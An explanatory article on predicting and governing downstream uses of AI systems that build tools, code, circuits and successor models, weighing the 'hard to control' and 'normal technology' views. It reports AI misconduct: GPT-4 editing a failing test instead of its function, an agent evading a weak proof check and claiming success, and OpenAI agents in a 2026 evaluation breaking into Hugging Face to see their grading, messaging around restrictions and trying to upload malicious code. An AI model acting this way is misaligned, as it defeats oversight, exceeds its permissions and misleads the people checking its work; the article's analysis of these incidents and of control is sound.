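# Foreseeing and governing the later uses of AI systems that make new tools

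## AI systems that make tools: terms and background

A tool-making AI system is one whose output is itself a tool, such as a computer program, a circuit design, a set of training data or another AI model. Most such systems in 2026 run on large language models. These models learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and their makers then train them further to follow instructions and write code. A model's developer is the company that trains it. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A downstream use is any use of the model, or of something it made, by people other than the developer.

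People have long used tools to make other tools, as when a lathe cuts parts for another lathe. The dispute about AI is over whether it is harder to predict where its products will end up and to intervene if they cause harm. This concern differs greatly between a video game and a successor model, so this section starts with what these systems make.

### Four kinds of tool-making

The most familiar kind of tool-making by AI is writing an application. A coding agent is a language model with software around it that lets it open files, run commands and test the results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes asking that model for a racing game and a diving game. Staff sent stock follow-ups such as "fix the bug" or "improve the game", and the agent kept revising the games over millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. By September the range included designs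 for physical objects. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) lists a printed circuit board and an animated car transmission among the things OpenAI's newer model can build in design software.

A model can also write reusable tools for its own later work. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, used one model to write tools and a cheaper one to use them. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was given three solved examples of a task and wrote a general Python function for it, then wrote tests from three further examples. If the function passed, GPT-4 packaged it with sample uses, and GPT-3.5 Turbo then only had to turn each new question into a call to the function. For the task of finding a meeting time for two people, GPT-4's function compared the free intervals in both calendars and returned the earliest overlap that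 was long enough. GPT-3.5 Turbo got every test question right with this function. When the models instead answered directly after seeing a few examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 18.9% right and GPT-4 got 55.6%. A call to GPT-4 cost more than fifteen times as much as one to GPT-3.5 Turbo, so having GPT-4 write a tool once saved money each time the cheaper model used it. A third model, the dispatcher, matched incoming questions to stored tools and chose correctly about 95% of the time.

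The checks on these tools were limited. When a test failed, GPT-4 rewrote the test's call to the function rather than the function itself. When GPT-3.5 Turbo made the tools instead, it failed all five attempts on three of the six tasks. On the hard tasks, it failed mainly because its functions worked for little beyond the examples. Cai and colleagues warned that models might produce incorrect or harmful tools and that more autonomy could mean less human control, but did not study either risk in depth.

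The survey *Large Language Model Agent*, published in March 2025, lists a few tool-making methods. A year later, the practice was part of ordinary work at OpenAI. While testing GPT-5.3-Codex, a researcher wanted to know how much the model got done per turn. The model wrote several simple text-matching classifiers to estimate, among other things, how often users had to clarify a request. It then ran them over all the session logs and reported the result.

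Finding new algorithms and physical designs is harder because there are no solved examples to show the model. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, works by variation and selection. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the evaluator typically comes from the user. Language models rewrite the better programs in the pool, the evaluator runs and scores the rewrites, and the high-scoring programs are used in the next round.

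Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2025) reported that the system of that name had found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, and had simplified an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips. It also reported a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, the system matched the best known answer in roughly three quarters of cases and improved on it in a fifth.

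According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), chip designers at Google now use the system regularly, and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describes one of its circuits as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the next generation of Google's chips. Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). By then Klarna, a payments company, had used it to work through nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks, and says it found rewrites "no engineer would have tried". *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system, built outside Google, that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks and gets good results from open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify.

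AI systems that make tools need people who know what to ask for. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes subject experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scores that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

The remaining kind of tool-making is helping to train a successor model. AlphaEvolve sped up one calculation by 23%, which cut the training time of Gemini, the model family it runs on, by 1%. OpenAI's staff used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug that model's training run and diagnose its test results. GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to have other models play a significant part in supervising its training. Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August 2026, up from none in February, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). "Leading"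 here means completing most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Claude's share of the progress may differ from its share of the work, and it does not yet work completely on its own. If it did, and built a successor that could do the same, that would be recursive self-improvement.

People other than the developers can also use this kind of system. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, tried GPT-6 Astra before its release and reported in September 2026 that the model helps users choose and train their own models, label the data and read the training logs.

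### From the developer to the user

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, it tested the new model and its predecessor by asking them for landing pages, the kind of web page a small firm might use to advertise a subscription.

The chain begins with the developer. For GPT-6 Astra, that is OpenAI, which chooses what the model learns from, which requests it should refuse and when to release it. Before release, OpenAI can observe much of what the model does. It says it monitors full records of the model's work inside the company, including its written reasoning, and requires the model to pass an evaluation before staff may use it. OpenAI can also slow the release, as it did with Astra to add safety testing.

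Once the model is on sale, the firm's programmer chooses what to ask it to do. The model still runs on computers that OpenAI controls, so OpenAI can screen requests and may send those that look risky for cybersecurity to an older model. A request for a sales page would pass the screening. If the firm ran an open-weight model on its own machines, nobody outside the firm could screen its requests.

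The coding agent then turns the request into files. The programmer controls most of this step. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, users choose which websites the agent may reach for each project, and they can follow its progress, redirect it and discard the result. OpenAI tells them to review the output carefully. But the model fills in whatever details a short request leaves out. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.3-Codex showed the yearly plan as a discounted monthly price instead of a yearly total, and included three customer quotes rather than one. These choices are defaults, which means they take effect unless someone chooses otherwise.

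When the application goes live, it is ordinary code on the firm's server and can run without further contact with the model. The firm decides whether to publish it, can read every line and can take it down. OpenAI could close the firm's account, which would stop the firm from using the model to make another page but would leave this one running. At JetBrains, a programming software company that uses AlphaEvolve, engineers likewise "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision".

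At the end of the chain, a visitor sees a price and decides whether to buy. The page need not reveal that a model chose how to show the price, or which model it was. The visitor can leave or complain, and a regulator who took up the complaint would have to work backwards from the page. The people who know about the page cannot change the model's behavior. OpenAI could, but it may know nothing about the page.

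### What one can predict and what one can govern

Predictions about an AI system can concern its capability, its behaviour or its use. Capability is what the system can do, behaviour is what it does when someone runs it, and use is what people do with it or with what it makes. In the sales page example, OpenAI could be confident that the model was capable of producing a working page. It was harder to guess the model's behaviour, such as advertising a monthly price. OpenAI had no way to know how the page would be used, including what it would sell and to whom.

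A model's behaviour can surprise its developers even when they have full access to it. OpenAI found that its early test data on GPT-5.3-Codex contained many "unusual and counter-intuitive results", because the model differed so much from earlier ones. AlphaEvolve is a small test of whether developers can predict how a system will be used. In May 2025 Google DeepMind expected it to help wherever an algorithm can describe the solution and a computer can check it, and named materials science, drug discovery and business among the likely fields. By July 2026 its users included Schrödinger, which simulates molecules for drug discovery, and the advertising group WPP, which used it to predict how campaigns would perform. The forecast held for broad fields, which are easier to predict than particular uses, and Google's control over who got early access also helped it hold.

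Governability has four parts: seeing (finding out that a use is taking place), tracing (establishing who is responsible for it), stopping (ending it), and correcting (repairing the fault behind it in every copy). A system can do well on one and badly on another. Google's rule for scheduling jobs in its data centres is code that people can read, so an engineer who finds a fault can edit it. Google DeepMind counts easy debugging among the rule's advantages. Nobody can edit a circuit in a finished chip, so engineers have to check it before manufacture. The stored functions in Cai and colleagues' system fall somewhere between these two cases. A mistake in one function affects every question that the dispatcher sends to it, but a single repair fixes the problem for all of them, provided that nobody has copied the function elsewhere.

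### Three older ideas

Poor prediction matters less when mistakes are easy to correct. David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston in Britain, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why prediction tends to fail first and correction later. While a technology is young, people could change it easily but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, firms, habits and infrastructure depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is called the Collingridge dilemma. He proposed deliberate trial and error, with small steps, flexible designs, decisions shared among many people, and mistakes that are found early and do little harm.

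With tool-making AI, both halves of the dilemma can be present at once. The effects of a newly written program are unknown, while the model that wrote it may already be part of a company's routine. Google DeepMind, for example, now calls AlphaEvolve a core component of its infrastructure, and the system still produces new algorithms. However, most of what such systems make is software, which is far easier to change than a power station and so suits Collingridge's remedy fairly well.

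Economists have two further terms for technologies with unusually wide effects. A general-purpose technology, in the account of Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, meets three conditions: many sectors apply it, it sets off further inventions in those sectors, and it improves rapidly itself. The electric motor, which changed factories, farms, shops and house-building, is a standard example. (Economists abbreviate the term to GPT, which has no connection with the names of OpenAI's models.)

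The other term, the "invention of a method of inventing", comes from Zvi Griliches's 1957 work on hybrid corn. Double-cross hybridisation gave breeders a way to produce many varieties, each suited to its locality, whereas an ordinary advance would have given them one. A method of inventing can be narrow. Genetically engineered laboratory mice, for example, changed biomedical research but have no obvious bearing on aerospace. Cockburn and colleagues thought that deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, might be both a general-purpose technology and a method of inventing. They grouped it with digital computing as a technology with "large and unanticipated impacts", and added that the dynamics of such technologies were still poorly understood.

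Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, find suggestive evidence that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, is also both. They are more guarded about the timing. About 17% of American firms used AI in March 2026, according to a representative Census Bureau survey; the figure was 88% in a McKinsey survey that included many large corporations. The surge in productivity from computers came about fifty years after the basic inventions.

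Some experts are reassured by the slow spread, while others are alarmed by the unanticipated impacts. After a workshop in July 2025, CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, reported no consensus on whether using AI in AI research would speed up progress or let it level off. It added that new data might not settle the question, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how such research works.

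People hold four competing positions on the later uses of AI systems that make tools. The first is that these uses are harder to foresee and control than those of earlier technologies, especially when the systems help make their own successors. The second is that AI is an ordinary general-purpose technology, which spreads only as fast as institutions can absorb it, and that institutions can govern it at the point of use. The third is control at the source, whose advocates argue that checks on finished products come too late, so governments and developers must restrict or slow the making of the most capable systems. The fourth emphasizes defaults. Its advocates argue that settings that a few developers choose early, and that few users ever change, later determine much of what the systems do in civilian and military hands.

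## The view that their uses are harder to foresee and control

People who think the later uses of tool-making AI are unusually hard to foresee and control make five arguments. They say that uses multiply at each step of making, that people no longer design or read each product, that development moves faster than the institutions that oversee it, that software can be copied at almost no cost, and that no general test can determine what every program will do. Any of these could be true even if the others are false. Several apply to all software, so it matters what AI adds in each case.

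### From Good's machine to complex systems

The view goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". The version that people still cite is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good added that it would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

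The argument depends heavily on its definition, which does not establish that anyone can build such a machine or that each round of improvement will be as large as the last. The argument is also about capability, and the uses of these machines will become harder to foresee only if human understanding falls behind as well.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of the CSET workshop, describes two ways that automated AI research, meaning the use of AI to speed up the work that improves AI, could add to the risks. First, people could understand and control less of the research, because it would yield fewer results that a person can read and competition would leave less time to read them. One participant from a leading AI company had used the company's internal tools to generate about a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have made himself.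 Second, everyone from researchers to the public would have less time to react. Companies' internal models might also pull further ahead of the ones they sell, so outsiders would be judging the risks by older systems.

People could lose understanding, time to respond, or both. Toner and colleagues describe four models of how automation might go, and the two risks combine differently in each. If gains compound into an explosion, people lose both. If AI does more and more of the research but its capabilities level off early (the "fizzle"), people understand less but have time to catch up. If AI automates only some tasks and the remaining ones slow overall progress, the pace stays manageable and people stay closely involved. In the "expanding pie" model, progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work, so people remain central, but it may still be too fast for anyone outside the company to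 keep up.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, raise a similar worry without assuming superhuman machines. They treat AI and its surroundings as a complex system, like an insect colony or a financial market, in which many parts interact and the behaviour of the whole is hard to infer from the parts. Such systems have feedback loops. For example, an algorithm that predicts house prices can influence the prices it uses for its next predictions. Similarly, text that models write ends up in the data used to train later models, so errors can compound.

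Complex systems also acquire new properties abruptly. Developers can predict fairly well how a model's average error in training will fall as they add data and computing power, but not which abilities it will gain. OpenAI's o3 model solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, when earlier models had solved 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to stay too hard for AI for several years.

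Governments regulate financial markets and power grids, which are also complex systems, so complexity alone does not make AI ungovernable. Kolt and colleagues themselves say the danger depends on how closely an AI system is connected to others, and that systems in closed settings probably pose less severe risks.

### Uses multiply at each step

Suppose a developer sells one model to 50 builders. Each builder makes 10 tools with it, and customers put each tool to work in 5 settings, such as a clinic, a school or a bank. That gives 50 × 10 = 500 tools and 500 × 5 = 2,500 uses, but the developer deals directly with only the 50 builders. If each of the 500 tools could make 10 more, and those also went into 5 settings each, the new tools would add 25,000 uses, and the developer would still deal directly with only the 50 builders.

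No counts of uses exist, but the output of code is growing quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that programmers and their agents saved about a billion changes to code in 2025 on GitHub, the platform on which much of the world's software is built. By the middle of 2026 they were saving 275 million a week, a pace of roughly 14 billion a year. These figures don't measure new uses, since a saved change may only correct a typing error.

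The multiplication in the illustration applies equally to a spreadsheet program or a lathe, but AI increases the numbers being multiplied. People who cannot program can now build tools, and so can models. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, for example, GPT-4 wrote functions for a cheaper model to use.

However, a developer mainly needs to foresee kinds of use, and the number of kinds grows more slowly than the number of uses. If most of 2,500 uses are ways of booking an appointment, one rule can cover all of those. The argument that uses are harder to foresee and control is strongest where a single unexpected use could do great harm, because there the developer cannot rely on knowing what is typical.

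### Nobody designs or reads each product

Leonardo de Moura created Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs that a computer can check. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), he argues that people stop reading code once it is good enough most of the time. He quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who accepts all of a model's changes and says "I don't read the diffs anymore" (diffs are lists of changes). An Anthropic employee describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

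Even people who want to read everything may not have time. As a second illustration, again with made-up numbers, suppose a team writes 100 changes a week and its reviewers spend an hour on each. With AI, the team writes 800 changes a week, but the reviewers still have only 100 hours. They can review 100 of the changes (12.5%) as thoroughly as before, or spend seven and a half minutes on each of the 800. Anthropic has reported about eightfold growth in code per engineer, though it warns that counting lines overstates the gain, and human review has become a bottleneck there. Reviewing 12.5% of the code may cover a quite different share of the risk. Reviewers who pick out the code that handles passwords and payments will cover much more of it than reviewers who pick at random.

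AI can also review code. At Anthropic, Claude now reads every proposed change before it joins the company's codebase. In a test on old changes, this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. That is a real gain, because Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed about two thirds of them. When versions of one model both write and review the code, they may also miss the same things. Kolt and colleagues point out more generally that failures in systems built on the same model can be correlated.

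Human review of code was never very reliable. The Heartbleed bug, which exposed the private communications of millions of people, was one person's mistake in one encryption library, and it survived two years of code review. Programmers have also long run machine code they never read, but a compiler produces that code by fixed rules from a program a person wrote. When a coding agent fills in the details of a short request, many of those details may be choices that no person made. This is new, and it makes it harder both to predict the code's behaviour and to trace responsibility for it.

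### Development outruns institutions

Kolt and colleagues warn that regulators of AI face what amounts to Collingridge's dilemma. In a complex system, harm can spread like an infection, so the harm from delay multiplies, while the burdens of acting early, such as requiring an extra safeguard, tend only to add up. They conclude that regulators should sometimes act on incomplete evidence, such as interim results from tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. They also call for action on a large enough scale, which may mean automated oversight where human checking cannot keep up, and for rules that change as evidence comes in. They criticise the EU's AI Act for defining systemic risk in terms of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, because the worst cascades may be neither actual nor reasonably foreseeable.

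One drawback of flexible rules is that they can be easy to abolish. The American executive order on AI of October 2023, for example, left much to the discretion of agencies and was easy to amend, but it was also easy to revoke, as President Trump did in January 2025.

Critics of precaution say it throws away the benefits of new technology. Kolt and colleagues answer that precaution can pass a cost-benefit test when a harm would spread fast and widely. That seems right, but whether a harm would spread this way has to be judged case by case. A fault in a tool that many firms use to trade shares could do so before anyone understood it, while a misleading price on one firm's sales page would not.

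People have long complained that technology moves faster than the law, but a technology that speeds up its own development would be new. How far AI does this is an empirical question. Even if AI does speed up its own development, institutions might get some warning. Some of the CSET participants expected that systems able to automate AI research would still need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error, before they could do much in fields such as medicine or manufacturing. Others thought the systems' skills would carry over to such fields almost at once.

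### Copies cost almost nothing

A large model is expensive to train but cheap to adapt, so thousands of applications may be built on the same one. Kolt and colleagues point out that a minor defect in the model can appear in all of them, and that an attack that works on one may work on the others. De Moura adds that someone who deliberately corrupted a model's training data could plant subtle weaknesses in every system for which it writes code.

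All software is easy to copy, which helps spread repairs as much as faults. Once engineers have fixed a shared library, they can send the fix to everyone who uses it. Programs that a model writes are harder to repair this way, because two of them can have the same weakness without sharing a line of code. Searching for the faulty code in one will then not find the other. Retraining the model would improve its future programs but would not change the existing ones.

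### No test works for every program

The remaining argument is mathematical. Some properties of a program concern its text, such as its length, while others concern what it does when it runs, such as whether it ever deletes a file. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is about the second kind. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. The theorem builds on Alan Turing's earlier result on the halting problem, that no algorithm can determine for every program and input whether the program will eventually stop.

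Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the same reasoning to harm. Their proof has four steps:

1. Suppose there were a function Harm(R, D) that could tell, for every program R and input D, whether running R on D would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
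3. HaltHarm harms people if and only if T halts on I. So applying Harm to HaltHarm would reveal whether T halts.
4. This would work for every T and I, which would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, the function Harm cannot exist.

To extend this to superintelligence, they assume that such a machine could run any program any computer can run, on input as complex as the state of the world, and that it could take at least one harmful action. Containing the machine would then require a function like Harm. They accept that approximate checks are possible, but say that these would always have some error rate, however small.

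*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), disputes the conclusion drawn from this. It points out that engineers need to know about particular programs, not all possible ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, and a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. CSER also suggests building AI systems that do not run arbitrary programs. This restriction is hard to apply to a coding agent, whose job is to write and run programs that nobody specified in advance.

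A better option for tool-making AI is a checker that approves a program only when it has a proof that the program follows a given safety rule, and rejects everything else. It will reject some safe programs, but it will never approve one that breaks the rule. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it rules out only a checker that classifies every program correctly.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems from parts that already have proofs, and combining them only in ways that preserve the proven properties. It also describes a "judge" function that examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. When the output is itself a program, the judge has to work out what that program will do, so Rice's theorem applies again and the judge must be of the refusing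 kind. Melo and colleagues consider the main practical difficulty to be defining what the judge should accept.

They also address the common objection that the theorem assumes unlimited memory, whereas real computers have a limited amount, so one could in principle check every case. But a system that reads L bits has 2^L possible inputs. A 40-character message at eight bits per character has about 10^96 possible values, far too many for any computer to check.

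The busy beaver problem shows how much can be proved without a universal test. It concerns Turing machines, which are simple model computers that follow a small table of rules. Each row of the table is called a "state". The task is to find which machine with a given number of states does the most before stopping, counting only machines that start on a blank tape and eventually stop. Alfonseca and colleagues used the problem to show how hard prediction is, since about 40 of the five-state machines seemed to run for ever but nobody had proved that they did.

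An online collaboration, made up mostly of people with no academic post, has since settled all of them. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer-checked proof that covers 181,385,789 machines. The longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps, and one researcher had predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this. The collaborators wrote methods that each dealt with a large family of machines, then proved the last 13 cases one at a time. One of those 13 settles into a repeating loop only after more than 10^51 steps, so running it and watching could not have revealed what it does. They also found six-state machines that they believe are much harder to decide.

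Rice's theorem applies to payroll software as much as to AI, so it cannot show that AI is harder to predict than earlier programs. In practice, payroll software has a specification, a precise statement of what it should do. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that general-purpose AI has none to check it against, and therefore proposes forecasting where a system will fail instead of trying to verify all of it. In its example, six self-driving systems each succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One fails mainly on winding roads, so its owner can keep it off them, while the failures of another follow no simple pattern. Predictability also matters in law, because liability often depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm.

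### Proofs that AI writes

A program that AI writes can have a specification even if the AI does not. Proving that a program meets its specification used to be too expensive for most software, because experts had to write the proofs by hand. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that a general coding agent, with no special training in proof, can now write complete proofs of lemmas, the intermediate results that make up a larger proof.

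De Moura describes an experiment in which Claude, with very little human guidance, rewrote the widely used compression library zlib in Lean. Claude then proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original, at every compression level, for any file under a gigabyte. The proof covers every such file, which no set of tests could do. But the theorem covers only the recovery of the original, so a program that did not shrink files at all could also satisfy it.

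De Moura, who has worked on Lean for more than twelve years, writes that a proof "cannot be gamed". *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports more mixed results. Its agents wrote security software with proofs that ruled out whole classes of fault, such as memory errors. But one encoder passed even though it was correct for only one of its possible settings, and a faulty method of deriving encryption keys met every proof requirement. In another case, the agent got around a weak check and reported success. The proofs can be valid in such cases, because the problem is in what people asked the agent to prove or in the checks around the proof.

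Scale is another limit. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 software projects with 2,705 specifications in total, and asked them to write the code and prove that it met every specification. In results from August 2026, the best agent completed 27 projects and proved nothing on the hardest. The agents tended to work on each specification separately when they needed to build up a set of lemmas to share across proofs. Agents could also prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy, which exposed several mistakes that human reviewers had missed.

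Ammann (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that agents now produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, while the ability to verify it has not kept pace. ARIA hopes to close the gap with AI-written proofs. If that works, it will address much of the worry about code that nobody reads, but it will do less to control how people use the software. A proof can establish that an encryption program never leaks a key, but a criminal could still use that program to lock a hospital out of its records as effectively as the hospital could use it to protect them.

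## The view that they are an ordinary general-purpose technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI may change society as much as electricity did, but over decades and with people in control throughout. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal technology", a category that includes electricity and the internet, to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and advise on how to treat it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that normal "doesn't mean mundane or predictable". They can therefore accept that nobody will foresee every use of a tool-making system. They still think people can govern these uses, because they expect people to have time to notice problems and many places to intervene.

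### Four stages at different speeds

Their case depends on separating four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and organisations adapt to it. Narayanan applies the stages to programming in a set of slides that shares the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*. The language model is the invention and the AI code editor is the product. People who make simple apps for themselves are the early adopters, and the later adaptation might be software that fits each user exactly.

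Product development is fast when mistakes do little harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed tests on more realistic roads, which produced better data. That loop took over two decades because developers could not safely make each round much bigger than the last. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the "capability-reliability gap", meaning that a system may be able to do a task long before anyone can depend on it. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they and several coauthors now propose that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy.

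A demonstration of AI tool-making can be far from a product. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs, so nobody outside the company could check whether the agents had copied existing systems. The critics still counted the project as evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

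Adoption and diffusion are slower still. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they rebuilt their factories around production lines, and the gains took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics. Generative AI seems to have spread faster. About 40% of American adults adopted it within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers reached 20% in three. But a computer cost far more than a chatbot account, and the comparison doesn't account for how much people use either one. The technology publisher O'Reilly quotes Narayanan citing OpenAI's figures that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users, and fewer than 7% of its paying users, had been using the more advanced models on a given day.

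For tool-making AI, this means that a tool can exist before anyone uses it. A coding agent might take an afternoon to write a program that schedules surgery. Before a hospital relies on it, somebody has to connect it to patient records, train the staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. At each step, someone can find a fault or refuse. So even if one model leads to thousands of tools, the most important uses will not all begin at once.

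Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. People who fear superintelligence mostly assume that a capable enough system will gain power, and they try to make sure it will use that power well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from gaining power. In a nuclear reactor, for example, narrow automated tools handle whatever needs superhuman speed, and people keep control of the plant. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing part of many jobs.

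### What events in 2026 changed

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argued that the benefits and risks of AI arise mainly from deployment, so the speed of laboratory progress has little direct effect on either. Events in the summer of 2026 were evidence against this view. Hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Other agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, or attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. All of this happened during testing, before customers had adopted the agents or sector regulators had anything to approve.

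In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they paid too little attention to the dangers of development and evaluation, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. They still think that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Control here means limiting what an agent can do and watching what it does, whatever its aims, while alignment means giving it the right aims. They would spend the next dollar on control rather than alignment, although they say control is still unsolved and will need new research as agents improve.

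They also claim support for their "continuity hypothesis", that dangerous behaviour will become visible before it becomes disastrous. The agents were bad at hiding their traces, and the public reacted fiercely although the harm was fairly small. This is some evidence for the hypothesis, but it comes only from incidents that somebody discovered, so it would leave out any agent that hid its traces well.

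Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, argues that calling the agents "rogue" treats their autonomy as the cause of the breach and hides OpenAI's part in creating the conditions for it. OpenAI had trained the agents to persist at hard tasks and left them free to choose their methods.

Narayanan has become more guarded about recursive self-improvement. O'Reilly quotes him as expecting it to follow the usual pattern of slow diffusion. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and names recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He still thinks that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation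 that will, among other things, measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and base their argument on downstream bottlenecks.

### Governing each use

If people and institutions keep control, much of the governing can happen where people use the tools. Medicine, aviation and finance already have rules of this kind. A drug designed by an AI system has to pass the same clinical trials as any other drug. Aviation authorities certify an aircraft's flight software whether a person or an AI system wrote it. In finance, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which pause trading when a price moves too fast. An exchange can use them without knowing how any of the trading programs work.

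The same reasoning can apply to deliberate misuse. Suppose someone asks an open-weight model, where nobody can screen the request, for help in making a dangerous virus, and the model supplies a usable genetic sequence. The sequence is only text, so the person still has to order the DNA from a company that makes it. The company checks who the customer is, compares the order with a list of dangerous sequences, finds a match and refuses. The attempt fails without any action by the model's developer or any change to the model. The check would work equally well on someone who had copied the sequence from a journal.

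One supplier's screening of orders against a list of dangerous sequences would fail if another supplier did not screen its orders, or if an AI system had designed a sequence unlike anything on the list. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) therefore recommends combining better screening with other defences. It proposes that governments also track access to dangerous materials, use AI to assess new compounds, and pay trusted experts to look for gaps.

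Kapoor and Narayanan call this approach resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their main precedent is the early internet, where worms spread through networks and did billions of dollars' worth of damage. People responded by rewarding those who reported flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and installing repairs faster, without restricting access to computers. During this rough transition, fifteen-year-olds could for a time bring down major websites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at similar risk from AI, and want experts to use AI to test these systems' defences.

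The alternative to resilience is to keep dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands. Kapoor and Narayanan think this needs strong justification. They are wary of measures that act on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restrict companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypass the normal legislative process. They also think restrictions would work for only a few months before others catch up. But resilience requires legislators, agencies and thousands of local organisations to act together. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American federal government is not known for doing this well, and the view's own supporters think the institutions it relies on need serious reform.

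Liability covers some harms that sector rules miss. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and want policymakers to make this clear. Whether a company is held liable depends partly on the legal standard. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that American courts used to hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous designs, even if they weren't at fault. Since 1998, influential guidance has recommended that judges weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, which is closer to asking whether the maker was careless. A developer might win such a case by arguing that its model was reasonably designed and that the defect was in a program the model wrote for somebody else.

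Courts can also act against the user. American judges have fined lawyers who filed documents citing cases that an AI system had invented, again without restricting the model. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Unlimited Liability* objects that this leaves professionals liable for errors they may not be able to detect. The objection is weak for invented cases, because a lawyer can check whether a case exists. It is stronger for a doctor or an accountant who depends on a long program that a model wrote.

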